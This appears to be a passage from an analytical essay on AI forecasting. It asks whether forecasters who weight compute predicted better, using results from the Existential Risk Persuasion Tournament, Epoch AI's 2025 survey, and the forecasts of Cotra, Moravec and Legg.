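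Some forecasts for the end of 2024 had already failed in 2023. Because the questions were about record spending, which can only rise, and record low prices, which can only fall, those forecasts must have allowed for too little spending or too small a fall in prices. At least some participants' expectations for compute were therefore too low, as the growth side of compute neglect predicts.

The same people also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

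| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The two errors are consistent with each other, but that does not show that one caused the other. Someone who expects everything to change slowly would make both. To distinguish general caution from neglect of compute, an analyst would have to check whether the people who forecast spending most accurately also forecast the benchmarks most accurately, and whether that still held after controlling for their accuracy on other questions.

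The Forecasting Research Institute's published summary does not compare participants' accuracy with the weight they gave compute, and it includes no scores for hardware prices or training spending. The full scoring, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions settled by mid-2025, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. The summary does compare accuracy on those questions with participants' estimates of long-term risks, and reports correlations close to zero.

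Overall accuracy would be a poor test of compute neglect anyway. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, even though the experts did clearly better on AI. Participants were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. General caution about progress would have helped on that question and hurt on the AI benchmarks, so combining the two hides the pattern needed for the test.

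Individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median of their forecasts showed no sign of beating it. This gives little support to forecasters who reason from compute, though they also extend trends. As the institute points out, the algorithm did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. It also extended the trend of whatever each question was about, which was usually not compute.

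Hadshar also put the superforecasters' expectations for prices, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model. With Cotra's own numbers, the model gave a 46% chance that developers could afford the compute for transformative AI (roughly, AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution) by 2050. With the superforecasters' numbers, it gave 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave even more conservative estimates.

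The superforecasters therefore differed from Cotra in two ways. They expected different rates of progress in the model's inputs, and they did not fully accept that affordable compute would lead to transformative AI. An importance rating could capture only the second difference. The tournament shows that both existed, but it will take decades to learn whether the superforecasters were wrong about the second.

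### Short timelines are not the same as weight on compute

Epoch AI reported that, among the 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. These timelines could stand in for the missing ratings of compute if, as many people would guess, the forecasters who expect human-level AI soon are also the ones who give compute the most weight.

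The people with shorter timelines had forecast higher benchmark scores, which helped them on some questions and hurt them on others, so neither they nor the people with longer timelines had much of an advantage. The median forecast was too low on a set of cybersecurity challenges, where it was 62% and the best system reached 82%, and on a set of everyday computer tasks, where it was 60% and the result was 72.6%. It was too high on a test of fixing real software problems, where it was 88% and the result was 80.9%.

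The groups also differed less than one would expect from their labels. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the "long timelines" group expected it in the 2030s. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest, the publication that ran it. Almost none doubted that AI will reach human level this century, and many people who give compute little weight may have that doubt.

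Even with a wider range of people, timelines would be a poor substitute for a compute rating, because a timeline depends on both how fast AI is advancing and how far it has to go. Two forecasters could agree that compute drives 70% of progress and that AI advances by one unit a year. Their timelines would still differ by 25 years if one thought human-level AI was five units away and the other thought it was 30.

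Real forecasters disagree in this way. Epoch AI mentions Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Erdil has also studied compute, measuring its contribution to image recognition with Besiroglu.

Forecasters can also have short timelines while expecting growth in compute to slow. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expects growth in training compute and human research labour to slow, which moves the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They still expect very rapid change because they think AI systems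 will take over AI research. A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing quickly but doubts that AI can automate research might predict a later date.

A one-year survey is also too short for attention to compute to improve forecasts. Many forecasters said they extended recent trends, which already reflect the effect of growing compute. The largest error was about AI companies' revenue, which grew about 4.8-fold, while many forecasters seemed to expect it to double or triple. Companies with more revenue can buy more chips, so people who underestimated revenue may also have underestimated compute, but no question in the survey tested this.

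### Moravec, Legg and Cotra

People who argue for paying attention to compute often cite individuals who did so early and seem to have been right, but observers choose these examples after seeing how things turned out. Imagine 100 people who each published a date for human-level AI, 40 of whom reasoned from compute. If everyone has a 5% chance of being nearly right by luck, about five will be, and about two of those will have reasoned from compute. Their success is evidence for reasoning from compute only if a larger share of the 40 than of the other 60 were nearly right, which is hard to check because people forget most of the forecasters who were wrong.

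A single survey wave can give a misleading picture of how well a group forecasts. In early 2023, the 2016 ESPAI forecasts alone would have suggested that conference authors predict AI very well, but the 2022 wave, drawn from the same two conferences, suggested that they predict it poorly.

Moravec's case also shows that how accurate a forecast looks can depend on what exactly it is taken to predict. If a dollar buys 32 times as much computation each decade, the million-fold gap he estimated in 1976 closes after 40 years, in 2016. Deep learning was advancing quickly by then, so 2016 looks good as an estimate of when hardware would make serious progress possible, but it would have been clearly wrong as a date for human-level AI.

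Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote in a blog post at the end of 2011 that his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028. He based this partly on the growth of computing power. The date has not yet arrived, but it now seems far less extreme than it did in 2011, when most experts expected human-level AI much later. That counts in Legg's favor, but one forecast isn't enough to tell whether he was right about compute or just happened to be optimistic about AI before a period of rapid progress.

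Cotra's record is more useful because she published each part of her reasoning. In 2020 she put her median date for transformative AI at 2050, then moved it to 2040 in August 2022. Her hardware-price forecasts turned out to be close, although in passages that Hadshar quotes she had called them the numbers most likely to prove "knowably mistaken". Her main error was in forecasting algorithmic progress, the part she had spent the least time on. She started from measured rates of improvement, including Hernandez and Brown's, but assumed slower progress because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve a general system than one built for a narrow benchmark.
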